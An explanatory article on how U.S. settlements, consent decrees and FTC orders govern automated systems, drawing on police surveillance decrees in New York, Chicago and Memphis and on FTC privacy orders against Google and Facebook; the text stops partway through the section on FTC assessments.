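# Litigation settlements and consent orders as a way to govern deployed AI systems

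## How a negotiated agreement becomes an enforceable order

A litigation settlement is an agreement that ends a lawsuit. A consent order is a settlement whose terms a judge or government agency has adopted as an official order. Both usually combine payments with conduct terms, which set out what the defendant must do or stop doing. In the United States, conduct terms have become one of the main ways the law governs automated systems already in use, such as software that matches faces for the police, screens tenants for landlords or decides who sees an advertisement for a flat. Few statutes specify in detail how such systems must behave, but a settlement can.

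Plaintiffs used settlements and consent orders against police intelligence files in the 1970s, and in August 2026 a group of 29 states obtained a consent judgment against Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. How well such an order controls a deployed AI system depends a good deal on general legal rules about who may go back to court if the defendant violates the order and how easily the defendant can get out of it.

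### From complaint to expiry

A case starts with a complaint, the document in which a plaintiff alleges what the defendant did and which laws the defendant broke. The plaintiff may be one person, a group suing as a class, or a government. Negotiation can begin before the plaintiff files the complaint, and government lawyers often file the complaint and the settlement on the same day.

A consent decree is a compromise. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986) repeats a passage from a 1971 antitrust case, *United States v. Armour*, which says that a decree has no purpose of its own because the parties' purposes are generally opposed, and the text reflects as much of each as their bargaining power and skill could secure. Judges therefore follow the wording closely. In *Armour*, a 1920 decree barred a meatpacker from other food businesses, and the Court declined to extend it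 to stop Greyhound, a bus company with food interests, from buying the meatpacker. This way of reading matters for any order about software because it leaves room for circumvention, which means reaching the restricted result by a route that the terms do not cover. Only breach, meaning conduct that the terms forbid, brings a penalty.

Some agreements then need a judge's approval. Brewer (2020) explains in *The Attorney General's Settlement Authority and the Separation of Powers* that most private settlements do not: the parties sign, the plaintiff drops the case, and the text may never appear on the public docket. Before a class action settlement can take effect, a judge must hold a hearing on whether the terms are fair to people who took no part in the talks. A consent decree also has no effect until a judge signs it.

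That scrutiny is usually light. In November 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan refused to approve a deal between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup, because the bank had neither admitted nor denied the allegations and the court did not know the facts. Shapiro (2013), in *Lessons from SEC v. Citigroup*, thought a reversal likely and argued that judges should check an agency for conflicts of interest and missing information, and otherwise leave the bargain alone. The appeals court overturned Rakoff's decision in 2014. Shapiro also recounts how Judge Stanley Sporkin rejected the government's settlement with Microsoft in 1995 because of a practice that the complaint had never mentioned. Within four months an appeals court reversed the decision and assigned the case to another judge. The complaint therefore limits the deal, and a judge will rarely add a term about a feature that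 nobody sued over.

At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, commissioners rather than a judge approve the order. They vote to accept the agreement, the public normally has 30 days to comment, and a second vote makes the order final.

During the compliance period that follows, the defendant changes the system, files reports and, under many orders, pays an outside person or firm to check them. Orders call this checker a monitor, auditor, assessor or reviewer, and the checker's powers vary widely. The last stage is expiry, the date on which the duties or the court's power over them end. The order has to specify this date because, as Brewer notes, a consent decree does not end automatically.

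### The four instruments

Almost everything that happens after signature depends on which kind of document the parties signed.

| Instrument | Who makes it binding | Who can enforce it | Penalty for breach | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private settlement agreement | The parties, by signing | The parties, through a new contract suit, or by motion if the first court kept jurisdiction | Damages, or an order to perform | As long as the contract provides |
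| Consent decree (or consent judgment) | A judge, by entering it as a court order | The parties, by motion in the same court | Contempt: fines until the defendant complies, compensation, in rare cases jail | A fixed term, or until the court ends it |
| FTC consent order | The commissioners, by vote | The FTC and the Justice Department, in federal court | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate, plus injunctions | Usually 20 years |
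| Assurance of discontinuance | A state attorney general, by accepting it | The attorney general, by suing | Depends on the state | As long as the promise provides |

An FTC order lasts 20 years, and the term restarts if the government sues over a breach. Violating the order can be expensive because each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation. But the agency alone decides whether to act, and the people whose data the company misused have no say.

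An assurance of discontinuance is a written promise that ends a state investigation without a court order, so a company that breaks it is not in contempt of court. In New York, the attorney general must instead bring an ordinary lawsuit, but evidence that the company broke the assurance counts as initial proof that it broke the underlying law, and the company then has to rebut that proof.

Defendants often have reasons to prefer a decree over a contract. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland*, the Supreme Court quoted a brief from the National League of Cities, whose members are usually the defendants. The League argued that a decree is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove first that a contract is valid. It also argued that one court can settle all later disputes about what the decree means, which spares a city conflicting obligations.

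### Why the court must keep its power over the deal

A judge who presided over a case does not automatically have the power to enforce the settlement that ended it. The leading authority is *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), which FindLaw reproduces. An insurance agent and an insurer settled orally in the judge's chambers, and the judge signed a dismissal that did not mention the settlement. Weeks later, they disagreed about files the agent was supposed to return. The insurer asked the same judge to enforce the settlement, and he claimed an "inherent power" to do so and ordered compliance.

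A unanimous Supreme Court reversed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that federal courts have only the powers that the Constitution and statutes give them, and that a broken settlement is a new contract dispute whose facts have little to do with the original case. The dispute belongs in state court unless there is a separate legal ground for hearing it in federal court. To avoid this, the parties can ask the judge to write the settlement's terms into the dismissal order, or to state in that order that the court retains jurisdiction, meaning that it keeps the power to enforce the agreement after the case closes. A breach then violates the order itself, according to a passage of *Kokkonen* quoted in a dissent in the Eleventh Circuit's *Bender v. Allegra* (1997).

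The dismissal order has to be worded correctly when the judge issues it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered a settlement that the United States had signed in 1985. The trial judge had also signed it, but more than three weeks after dismissing the case, and the dismissal order neither reserved jurisdiction nor included the terms. Some three decades later, the plaintiffs won an enforcement order from the trial court but lost it on appeal for that reason. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois warns lawyers in its guidance that, under rulings of the appeals court above it, merely stating that the judge retains jurisdiction may not be enough when the dismissal is "with prejudice", that is, final. The safer course there is to put the terms into the order.

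### What the parties may promise, and to whom

A consent decree can go further than any judgment the plaintiff could have won, according to the main holding of *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (also called *Local No. 93*, after the union that appealed). An organization of Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city of Cleveland for discrimination, and the two sides agreed to a decree that reserved a share of promotions for minority candidates. The union objected that the civil rights statute barred courts from ordering benefits for people who had not suffered discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled that this limit on what judges impose did not apply to the decree because its duties came from the parties' consent.

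The Court did set limits. A decree must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the complaint, and further the aims of the law behind the suit. It may not require anything illegal. Justice Byron White, dissenting, found it "untenable" that a judge could sign a decree ordering an employer to do what no judge could have ordered after a trial, and that objection persists. Settlements would be of little use for governing automated systems without the majority's rule, which allows such decrees. A court that found a face-matching program unlawful might only forbid the unlawful use, while a decree can prescribe error rates, log formats and training hours that appear in no statute.

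Consent also limits who is bound by a decree and who can enforce it. Cleveland's union had a right to present evidence and objections, but it could not veto a deal between two other parties. Those parties, in turn, could not settle the union's claims or impose duties on it. Only parties can face contempt for breaking the terms, except that federal rules extend an injunction to a party's employees and agents, and to anyone who knowingly helps it disobey. A software supplier that never signed is not bound unless it falls into one of those groups. The Supreme Court remarked in *Blue Chip Stamps* (1975) that people outside a decree cannot enforce it, even if the parties meant it to benefit them. Some lower courts have made exceptions, but seldom when the government was the plaintiff. Someone whom a system misidentifies after the settlement therefore has to bring a new suit under ordinary law,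 unless the case was a class action and they belong to the class.

In most agreements, the defendant either denies wrongdoing or neither admits nor denies it. Defendants avoid admissions because later plaintiffs can use them as evidence. A finding after trial can also stop the defendant from contesting the same point again. Shapiro quotes the law professor Joseph Grundfest, a former securities commissioner, as saying that "no rational defendant" would admit wrongdoing to settle.

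A settlement also sets no precedent for later cases, because no judge has decided what the law requires. Hester, in *Consent Decrees as Emergent Environmental Law*, writes that settlements "leave no footprints", and counts this among their main attractions for litigants. Hester argues that decrees can still shape law by serving as test beds for rules that regulators adopt later. But the order does not bind a rival company, even one with an identical algorithm.

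### What it takes to prove contempt

Civil contempt exists to force compliance or to compensate the other side, while criminal contempt punishes and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A party alleging civil contempt must generally show, by clear and convincing evidence, that a valid order existed and that the defendant knew of it and disobeyed it. That standard is higher than the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not".

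The order must also be clear. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Longshoremen's Association, Local 1291 v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967), a judge had fined a dockworkers' union $100,000 a day without explaining which acts broke the order. The Court threw out both the fine and the order because a federal injunction must state in specific terms what it commands or forbids. The Court later held unanimously, as SCOTUSblog's *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) records, that a judge may find civil contempt only if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. *Taggart* concerned a creditor in a bankruptcy, but the test comes from an 1885 decision about injunctions generally, as the law firm Reed Smith noted in *US Supreme Court establishes objective no fair ground of doubt standard* (2019). The test is objective because states of mind are too hard to prove,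 so a defendant's sincere belief that it was obeying the order is not in itself a defence.

Vague terms protect the defendant. If an order requires "reasonable steps to reduce bias", nearly any half-hearted measure leaves a fair ground of doubt about whether the defendant complied. A compliance metric, a number against which someone tests the system's behaviour, leaves much less doubt.

Judges vary in how hard they press for compliance once they have found a breach. Brewer, drawing on research by the law professor Nicholas Parrillo, reports that courts are remarkably unwilling to fine federal officials or to threaten them credibly with jail, and that officials comply mostly because of professional norms and public shame. Courts have been harsher with states. When Arizona failed to fund English teaching as a federal court had ordered, the judge set fines that rose from $500,000 to $2 million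 a day. The legislature passed a funding law after the fines had exceeded $20 million, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Horne v. Flores* (2009).

### Changing a decree, or ending it early

A defendant who wants relief from a federal decree files a motion under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule allows relief on any of three grounds: the defendant has satisfied the decree, another court has overturned an earlier judgment on which the decree is based, or applying the decree in future is "no longer equitable". Nearly all disputes over these motions concern the third ground.

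The modern test for modifying a consent decree that reforms a public institution comes from a dispute over a jail in Suffolk County, Massachusetts. In 1979 county officials agreed to build a jail with single cells for people awaiting trial, based on projections that the number of inmates would fall. The number rose instead, and in 1989, with the jail still unfinished, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The trial judge refused, applying a 1932 precedent that seemed to require proof of "grievous wrong". In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court replaced that standard with a two-step test. The party seeking the modification must show a significant change in facts or law, and then show that the proposed modification is suitably tailored to that change.

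*Rufo* gives parties less room to change a consent decree than it first seems to. Inconvenience is not a sufficient reason. A party that relies on events it anticipated when it signed must meet a heavy burden, including proof that it made a reasonable effort to comply. And a court should fix the problem that the changed circumstances created, without reducing the whole decree to the constitutional minimum. vLex's *Inmates of Suffolk County Jail v. Rufo* shows that the sheriff lost again when the case went back to the trial judge.

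In 1996, Texas officials signed a decree of about 80 pages on health care for more than a million poor children, which covered even the staffing of toll-free telephone lines. When the families tried to enforce it, the officials argued that a federal court could act only if they had also broken the federal Medicaid statute. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that federal courts are not reduced to "approving consent decrees and hoping for compliance". But he added that control should return promptly to the state once the decree has achieved its goals, and he pointed officials to Rule 60(b)(5).

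Five years later, the Court broadened that qualification in *Horne*, the Arizona case. A five-justice majority held that the lower courts had focused too narrowly on whether the state had provided the ordered funding. They should have asked whether Arizona was still violating the federal statute. If the state had put a "durable remedy" in place by some other means, continued enforcement would be improper. The Court also worried that officials sometimes welcome a decree because it binds their successors.

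*Frew* and *Horne* are in tension. Under *Frew*, a public defendant must honour promises that exceed the law while the decree is in force. Yet under *Horne* it may win release by showing that it now meets the law, whether or not it kept those promises. This most endangers the terms that make a decree worth having, which are those no trial would have produced. How far *Horne* reaches is unclear. The order in that case followed a trial rather than a settlement, and *Saving 60(b)(5)* (Kelley, 2015) describes confusion among lower courts over whether the ruling covers consent decrees at all, and over what counts as a durable remedy.

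Companies may face a stricter test when they ask to modify an order. *Rufo* based its flexible standard partly on the public's interest in well-run institutions, and *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) found courts divided on whether that standard applies elsewhere, such as to antitrust decrees. A firm under an FTC order petitions the Commission rather than a court, and the state courts that oversee several of the agreements with AI companies apply their own rules.

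### An invented case

Suppose a city runs street cameras with face-matching software. Residents bring a class action alleging that the searches are unconstitutional, and a federal judge signs a consent decree. Under the decree, the police may run a face search only when investigating a homicide, rape or robbery. They must log every search and send the log to the residents' lawyers each quarter. The decree lasts four years, and the court retains jurisdiction for the same period, as a federal court did in Detroit's 2024 settlement over facial recognition.

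In year two the log shows 60 searches in shoplifting cases. The lawyers complain to the city, but the searches continue. The lawyers then file a motion to enforce the decree and hold the city in contempt, attaching the decree, the log and a sworn statement about where the log came from. Under *Frew*, they have to prove only that the city violated the decree, not that searching for a shoplifter is unconstitutional. The city replies that one of the shoplifters threatened a guard, which would make that crime a robbery. There may be a fair ground of doubt about whether the decree barred that search, but there is none about the other 59. The judge orders the city to block any search that lacks an eligible case code, pay the residents' legal fees, and pay $5,000 for each future forbidden search.

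If the two sides had signed a private contract and the judge had dismissed the case without mentioning it, the residents would probably now be starting a new suit in state court to prove the contract and the breach.

In year three, a new police chief wants to end the decree. The city files a motion under Rule 60(b)(5) and now bears the burden of proof, which the chief's preferences will not meet. A rise in shoplifting is a change of fact, but a city that signed a list of three crimes presumably knew that others existed. The heavy burden from *Rufo* therefore applies, and the log from year two makes it hard for the city to claim a reasonable effort to comply. A new state statute on face searches would be a better argument, though the judge might still rewrite only the clause that the statute affects. The city's best chance is to argue under *Horne* that its searches now satisfy the Constitution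 and that its safeguards will last, citing a written policy, the software block and a clean log since the contempt ruling. The residents would answer that one clean year under threat of fines proves little. They could also ask the judge to extend the decree, but they would have to show a significant change of their own.

The city must obey the decree until the judge rules. If the judge denies both motions, the decree expires at the end of year four, and the police may then search for shoplifters again, subject only to the law that applied before the lawsuit.

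## Court orders on police intelligence gathering, 1971 to the present

Real consent decrees can last far longer than the four years in that example. A federal judge approved one governing the Memphis police in 1978, and it still binds them. New York's began in 1985 and has no end date, while Chicago's ran from 1982 to 2009. All three grew out of lawsuits against "red squads", police units that kept files on political activists, mostly on paper. The decrees are therefore a long test of whether a negotiated limit on collecting information can survive a change in the tools for collecting it.

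### New York: files that no outsider read

In 1971 the lawyer Barbara Handschu, the activist Abbie Hoffman and 14 others sued New York City over a police intelligence unit, the Special Services Division, alleging that its surveillance violated the constitutional rights of political and religious groups. The list of defendants in *Handschu v. Special Services Division* (1985) ends with "various unknown employees" of the police "acting as undercover operators and informers". Judge Charles Haight of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved a consent decree in March 1985. The police still call its rules the Handschu guidelines.

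Under the decree, the police could investigate political activity only if they had specific information about a crime. A three-member Authority had to approve longer investigations and the use of undercover officers. Two of its members were senior police officials and the third was a civilian chosen by the mayor, so the department held a majority on the body that supervised it.

In September 2002, a year after the attacks on the World Trade Center, the department asked Haight to loosen the rules, and in 2003 he did. Detectives could now open an inquiry on information indicating the possibility of a crime, and an internal police committee took over the approvals. Haight at first left the new guidelines out of the decree. After it emerged that officers had questioned arrested anti-war protesters about their politics, he added the guidelines to the decree so that the plaintiffs' lawyers could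 seek contempt if the police broke them.

The lawyers could do that only if they learned of a breach. In 2011 Associated Press reporters revealed that a police Demographics Unit had been mapping Muslim life in and around the city, including mosques, cafés and student groups. The Handschu lawyers went back to court, and in 2013 a group of Muslim New Yorkers filed a separate suit, *Raza v. City of New York*. That year the city council also created an inspector general for the police, who was the first person outside the department able to routinely open its intelligence files. This power came from a local law, not from the decree.

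In 2016 the New York City Department of Investigation published the inspector general's results in *An Investigation of NYPD's Compliance with Rules Governing Investigations of Political Activity*. Inspectors took a random sample of intelligence cases closed between 2010 and 2015 and checked the dates in the paperwork against the time limits in the guidelines. A preliminary inquiry may run for 180 days, a full investigation for a year, and the use of an informant or undercover officer for 120 days before the police need new approval.

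The department missed the deadline for renewing an investigation 53.5% of the time, and investigations that overran continued for an average of 22 days without approval. About a quarter of the renewals came more than 31 days late. The committee that grants them meets monthly, so at least one meeting had probably passed in each of those cases. When the inspectors recalculated the delays using the department's list of approval dates, the share of late renewals rose to 55.8%. For informants and undercover officers, the department missed 57.3% of the deadlines, by an average of 31 days.

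The written reasons were worse than the dates. Each request to use an undercover officer or informant was supposed to explain that person's role, and none in the sample did. For more than a decade, officers had pasted in the same stock paragraph, including its typing error. No extension of a preliminary inquiry gave the specific reasons the guidelines require.

The audit is strong evidence about procedure but weaker evidence about whether the police should have opened the cases, because the inspectors did not reinvestigate any of them. They reported that every file contained enough facts to justify opening a case, and that more than 95% of the files concerned Muslims or political activity associated with Islam. They also found no sign that meeting the deadlines would have harmed any of the investigations they reviewed. Police Commissioner William Bratton treated the finding that the cases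 were justified as independent confirmation that the department acted within the law, according to CBS News' *Inspector General Review Finds NYPD Needs To Do A Better Job*. The ACLU, the civil liberties group whose lawyers represented the *Raza* plaintiffs, replied that its lawyers had seen police records with no valid reason for opening or extending investigations of Muslims.

By then the city had negotiated a deal to end both lawsuits. The NYCLU (2016), the ACLU's New York branch, posted the public notice in February, and Haight took comments and held hearings in the spring. The deal restored a civilian representative to the police committee. Haight rejected the deal on October 28, two months after the audit came out, because he thought the representative had too little power over a department that had been ignoring its own deadlines.

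Judges usually approve such agreements, but here a refusal led to better terms. In the version Haight approved in March 2017, the civilian representative may report violations to the judge at any time and must report systematic ones. The mayor cannot abolish the post without the court's permission. The police also promised not to open investigations in which race, religion or ethnicity is a substantial or motivating factor. These terms have no general expiry date, so they still bind the department in 2026 unless a judge has released it. There is no public sign that one has.

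### Chicago: too many details

Chicago's police had compiled files on a wide range of groups since the 1930s, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *Federal Judge Rejects City's Efforts to Modify Police Spying Guidelines*. In 1974 and 1975, two groups of plaintiffs, one led by a local coalition called the Alliance to End Repression and the other by the ACLU, sued the city and the federal government. The city agreed to a decree in 1981, before any trial, and a court approved it in 1982. The decree barred the police from gathering information about activity that the First Amendment protects, such as speech, assembly and worship, unless a criminal investigation made this unavoidable. It also included many detailed restrictions related to that rule.

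The city later asked for looser terms, and the trial court refused. On appeal to the Seventh Circuit, in *Alliance to End Repression v. City of Chicago* (2001), the city argued that police culture and the threats from politically motivated criminals had changed so much that most of the decree was obsolete, and that control should return to local government as soon as the decree's aims allowed. Judge Richard Posner agreed. He thought the decree's "dizzying array of highly specific restrictions" kept the police from watching a violent group until it was too close to acting. The appeals court relied on the flexible test from *Rufo* and left only the core of the decree, chiefly the ban on investigations meant to deter or interfere with free expression.

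Posner issued this ruling in January 2001, eight months before the September 11 attacks, which New York would later cite. Chicago won its release by arguing generally that times had changed, and the decree's detail made that argument easier to make. Specific terms are easier to enforce because contempt law requires specificity, but they reflect police work at the time the parties wrote them.

One surviving term required the judge to review an independent audit before anyone could change or end the decree again. When the city asked to end it, the ACLU accused officials of obstructing auditors and destroying documents to hide an investigation of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace group. Courthouse News reported that Judge Joan Gottschall found no evidence of organized unlawful activity against individuals and wrote that the decree was "probably ripe for dissolution". She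 still refused to dissolve it because the city had not submitted the audit. The decree ended in 2009.

### Memphis: a decree that the police forgot

The Memphis police set up a Domestic Intelligence Unit in 1965. It collected information on civil rights leaders, union organizers and opponents of the Vietnam War, until a veteran of the war discovered that the police had a file on him. In September 1976, Chan Kendrick, the director of the Tennessee ACLU, sued with other residents and the ACLU's local chapter. They alleged that the police then burned the unit's files to keep them from the court.

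The city settled in 1978 and accepted limits that went well beyond what the Constitution required. It promised not to engage in "political intelligence", which the decree defined as any investigative activity relating to a person's beliefs, associations or other use of First Amendment rights, including the "gathering", "maintenance" and "storage" of information. The decree also prohibited infiltrating political groups and recording who attended demonstrations. The police director had to approve in writing any criminal investigation that might pick up information about protected activity.

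Hardly anyone in the Memphis police department learned what the decree said. It required the city to familiarize officers with its contents, but the police did not add it to their policy manual until December 2010, according to a newspaper story that pogowasright.org reposted as *Memphis police adopt federal court's no-spy order into policy* (2010). The manual's single page on the subject did not define political intelligence.

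In 2017 *The Commercial Appeal* revealed that Memphis kept a list of people who could enter City Hall only with a police escort. Several were activists with no criminal history. Four people on the list sued to enforce the decree. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Blanchard v. City of Memphis*, Judge Jon McCalla dismissed them because only an original party could enforce it. The ACLU of Tennessee had joined the suit by then, but the city argued that this organization was not an original party either, since the decree named the "American Civil Liberties Union in West Tennessee, Inc.", and nobody had ever registered a corporation under that name.

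McCalla had to hear evidence about the chapter's bylaws and board seats from the 1970s before he could rule on the surveillance. He concluded that the chapter and the state organization were legally the same. If he had decided otherwise, the decree might have had no active enforcer. As a decree ages, it depends more on whether the plaintiff still exists and can prove its identity.

### What the police did with software

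The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Opinion and Order* (2018) describes a counter-terrorism office that had gradually begun monitoring protests. One of its former commanders testified that the office spent about 35% of its time on terrorism in 2016 and 2017. Officers elsewhere in the department sent it flyers, photographs and names. The office also shared personal information with outsiders who asked, including the head of security at AutoZone, a car-parts retailer.

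In 2009 Sergeant Timothy Reynolds created a Facebook account under the name "Bob Smith" to investigate gangs, and from 2016 he used it to monitor protesters. He befriended hundreds of people, asked activists about their plans and talked his way into a private group, where he learned that members intended to disrupt the city zoo. At the department's Real Time Crime Center, a hub for live camera feeds, an officer searched for "Black Lives Matter" in a social media collator, a program that gathers posts from many sites. Other officers used a camera feed and a Facebook post to identify people at a protest and placed them on a chart of relationships.

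The city's main defence was that the police had been trying to protect the public. Some of the decree's terms applied only to actions "for the purpose of political intelligence", which the city took to mean actions with no other purpose. McCalla answered that a force of more than 2,000 people always has several purposes, so on the city's reading no one could ever break those terms. One purpose can also serve another, as when an officer watches traffic to write speeding tickets and writes tickets to make roads safer. McCalla accepted that public safety was the department's overall aim but still held the city in contempt.

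The ACLU did not win on everything. McCalla found no proof that the police had harassed anyone or that the city had treated protesters unfairly when it issued permits. He thought the officers had acted in good faith. Several believed that "political intelligence" meant spying with a partisan motive. He wrote that even simple training for a few units might have prevented all the violations.

McCalla based the sanctions on that diagnosis and did not impose a fine. He ordered the city to define the term in its policy, train the units concerned, set up the missing approval process and write guidelines for searching social media. The city also had to pay for an independent monitor and cover the ACLU's legal fees. The most original sanction required the city to give the court, every three months, a sealed list of all the search terms that officers had used to collect information on social media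 while on duty.

### Where the old wording worked and where it failed

The 1978 text bans activities without naming machines, so most of it was easy to apply to software. Using a false name on Facebook, for example, is still a way to pose as a member of a group. The wording that was hard to apply described tasks that once took effort but that computers now perform unprompted. The table compares the original wording with its application in 2018 and with the replacement terms in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Judgment and Decree* (2020).

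| 1978 rule | What it met in 2018 | McCalla's view in 2018 | Terms since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "gathering" of information about beliefs | A search for "Black Lives Matter" across social media | Breach, because beliefs were the subject of the search | Police may view social media for a legitimate law enforcement purpose |
| No posing as a member of a political group | The "Bob Smith" account | Breach | Undercover accounts allowed for criminal investigations, under supervision |
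| No "maintenance" or "storage" of such information | Street cameras that save terabytes of video | The definition is "likely outdated" | Footage may stay on a camera until new footage overwrites it |
| The police director approves sensitive criminal investigations | More investigations than one person could review, according to the city | Breach, because the city had no approval process at all | Trained deputies may approve them, for up to 90 days at a time |

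For the first row, McCalla asked whether an officer had gone looking for protected activity. An officer who searches for "Black Lives Matter" has gathered political intelligence, even if the results reveal a crime. But an officer who searches for "kill police" and happens to find a peaceful rally called "Do Not Kill Police" has not gathered political intelligence, because the search was about threats. Likewise, a body camera may record a passerby wearing a political T-shirt.

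This test depends on a person deciding to investigate. In 1978 somebody had to open a folder and put a page in it, so storing information was as deliberate as collecting it. A street camera stores everything it records without anyone deciding to keep it. McCalla therefore read the decree as a ban on deliberate investigative acts, which allowed the cameras, but he saw that the same reading could one day allow too much. He warned that if algorithms analyse public surveillance by themselves, some investigations may become passive, which would erode the distinction the definition depends on. He also mentioned facial recognition.

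Two years later the parties rewrote the decree for modern technology. The new text covers social media, undercover accounts, body cameras and the zoom function on street cameras. It does not mention facial recognition or automated analysis. The general ban still applies to both, but if a program flags protesters without a request from an officer, anyone who challenges it under the ban will have to argue over whether that counts as investigating.

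The rewriting also changed the central definition, perhaps by more than the court acknowledged. The old definition of political intelligence covered any investigative activity *relating to* someone's beliefs, associations or protected speech. The new term, "First Amendment-related intelligence", covers only activity that the police undertake "due to or on the basis of" them. An earlier draft would have been narrower still because it contained the word "solely", to which one of the monitor's experts, Rachel Levinson-Waldman, objected in court. If an officer searches for news of a march in order to plan road closures, the search relates to a protest, which was enough in 1978. Under the new wording, the city can argue that traffic prompted the search, although McCalla regarded the old and new terms as equivalent and may read them that way in a future case.

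### What the city asked for and what it got

The city had wanted much more. Days before the 2018 trial, it asked McCalla to scrap or modify the whole decree, arguing that society had changed so much in 40 years. In 2019 it asked for urgent relief from Section I, which forbids the police to "cooperate with" any other agency in conduct that the decree prohibits. The city claimed that this clause kept officers out of joint work on gangs and terrorism. McCalla refused, finding that the clause allows joint criminal investigations as long as the partners are not collecting political intelligence.

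The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Opinion and Order* (2020) addresses the issues that remained after mediation. The two sides had agreed on sixteen changes, but Judge McCalla could accept them only if they met the federal rule on modification. He found that "astonishing technological change" justified them.

McCalla again refused to alter Section I. The city now wanted permission to receive political intelligence that another agency had collected, provided that Memphis used it for a legitimate police purpose. This would have let the police obtain from a partner what they were not allowed to gather themselves. The city also offered little evidence that it needed the change. The police director could not recall a single criminal investigation that had begun with a bulletin from the state's intelligence-sharing center. McCalla blamed officers' confusion about the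 clause on the city, which had not passed on his earlier ruling. Nearly two years after the contempt finding, the city still had not carried out the court-approved audit program or written the social media guidelines.

McCalla also announced that he was rejecting the city's changes to Section H, which covers sharing personal information from criminal investigations. But the decree he signed the same day contains one of them. Section H used to forbid passing such information to anyone except another law enforcement agency that was investigating a crime. It now forbids such sharing only when it is "for the purpose of First Amendment-related intelligence".

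### Memphis in 2026

Edward Stanton, a former federal prosecutor, became the monitor in December 2018. He and his team helped write policies and reviewed individual requests. In May 2020, for instance, Stanton promptly cleared the police to act on a post that called for killing officers "for sport".

In January 2025 McCalla approved a plan to wind down the monitoring. Two of the police department's legal advisers would take over as compliance officers, advised by three of Stanton's experts. After a transition of some months, this arrangement would run for up to two years, though the city could ask to end it after 18 months. The ACLU of Tennessee supported the plan, but Bruce Kramer, the lawyer who brought the original case in 1976, did not. "They're only going to see what the city wants to give them," he said in the Institute for Public Service Reporting's *Judge Weakens Protections Against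 Police Spying, Critics Charge*.

The handover was due by the end of September 2025, but the city failed to meet the conditions, and Stanton was still in place in June 2026. Meanwhile, the federal government announced that it would send agents and National Guard troops to Memphis. The ACLU of Tennessee's *Critical Compliance Requirements Under the Modified Kendrick Consent Decree* (2025) reminded the police that the decree still applied and demanded written limits on sharing information with the federal forces. Section I, which the city had twice tried to weaken, had become one of the most important parts of the decree.

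A new contempt motion, dated June 23, 2026, followed a "No Kings" march on March 28, one of many held across the country that day against the federal government. Officers pepper-sprayed people near the end of the march. In *ACLU-TN's Motion for an Order to Show Cause* (2026), the ACLU of Tennessee alleges that the police interfered with protected speech and broke the rule on written approval, which McCalla had already found them to have ignored in 2018. According to the motion, nobody sought approval before the police response. On April 16 the department issued a broad approval for future operations, without the written findings that the decree requires. The police have pointed out that the marchers had no permit. The court has not yet ruled on the motion, so the ACLU's claims remain allegations.

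### Who could notice a breach, and how fast

For most of the decree's life, only the New York police department could see the files. The court approved the decree in 1985, and the first routine outside review came 31 years later. By then, the pasted paragraph with its typing error had gone uncorrected for more than ten years. Since 2017 the civilian representative has been able to attend the monthly meetings and should notice a missed deadline within weeks. But a representative who sees only what reaches the committee is less likely to notice surveillance that officers never submit.

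Chicago's decree provided for an outside audit, but the city could delay the audit and, if the ACLU was right, influence it. Gottschall's ruling did not confirm any organized spying, so there is no detection time to compare with those of the other cities. Because she insisted on the audit, delay hurt the city by keeping the decree in force until the paperwork arrived.

Breaches in Memphis took anywhere from days to decades to detect. The failure to train officers went on for most of 40 years. The police began using the "Bob Smith" account against protesters in 2016, and this came out within about two years, but only because a newspaper had exposed the escort list and the lawsuit then forced the city to produce records. After the 2026 march, the ACLU of Tennessee wrote to the monitor within four days. That possible breach was easier to notice than a database search would be, because it took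 place on a public street in front of cameras.

The Memphis list of search terms comes closest to providing one. It lets the court see a forbidden search within about three months, without a leak or a new lawsuit. But the list records only what officers typed, so it would not show faces or accounts that a program picked out by itself.

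## Federal Trade Commission orders against data companies, 2011 to 2026

A company that settles with the FTC over its use of data usually chooses and pays its own assessor, whereas the monitor in Memphis answered to a judge. The public sees little of the assessor's reports. The FTC has supervised Google on these terms since 2011 and Facebook since 2012.

Both orders settled charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. When a member of the public urged it to fine Facebook, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to do so, but that Facebook could face penalties if it later broke the order. A first order therefore costs a company little at the time, and its main effect is to make later violations expensive if they are detected.

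### What the standard order contains

The Facebook order of July 2012, printed in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, is typical. Facebook may not misrepresent how well it protects users' information, or how much of it outside apps can access. It must run a "comprehensive privacy program" to list privacy risks, adopt controls against them and test those controls. An outside professional with at least three years' experience in the field must assess the program after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. An FTC official must approve the assessor. Facebook must also keep, for five years, any document that calls its compliance into question.

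The order was due to end in July 2032 unless a suit over a violation restarted the term. At the time, each violation could cost up to $16,000.

Megan Gray, a lawyer and fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that breach of such an order is easier to prove than contempt of court. The government has to meet only the ordinary civil standard of proof and need not show harm. But the FTC normally has to refer the case to the Justice Department. It must also prove that a privacy program was not "reasonably designed", and Gray doubts that experts agree on what this means. A company whose privacy policy promises users almost nothing also has an advantage, since it has few promises to break.

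### How an assessment works

FTC officials at first described the outside checks as audits. David Vladeck, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies were keeping their commitments. But the orders use the word "assessment", which allows a much weaker check.

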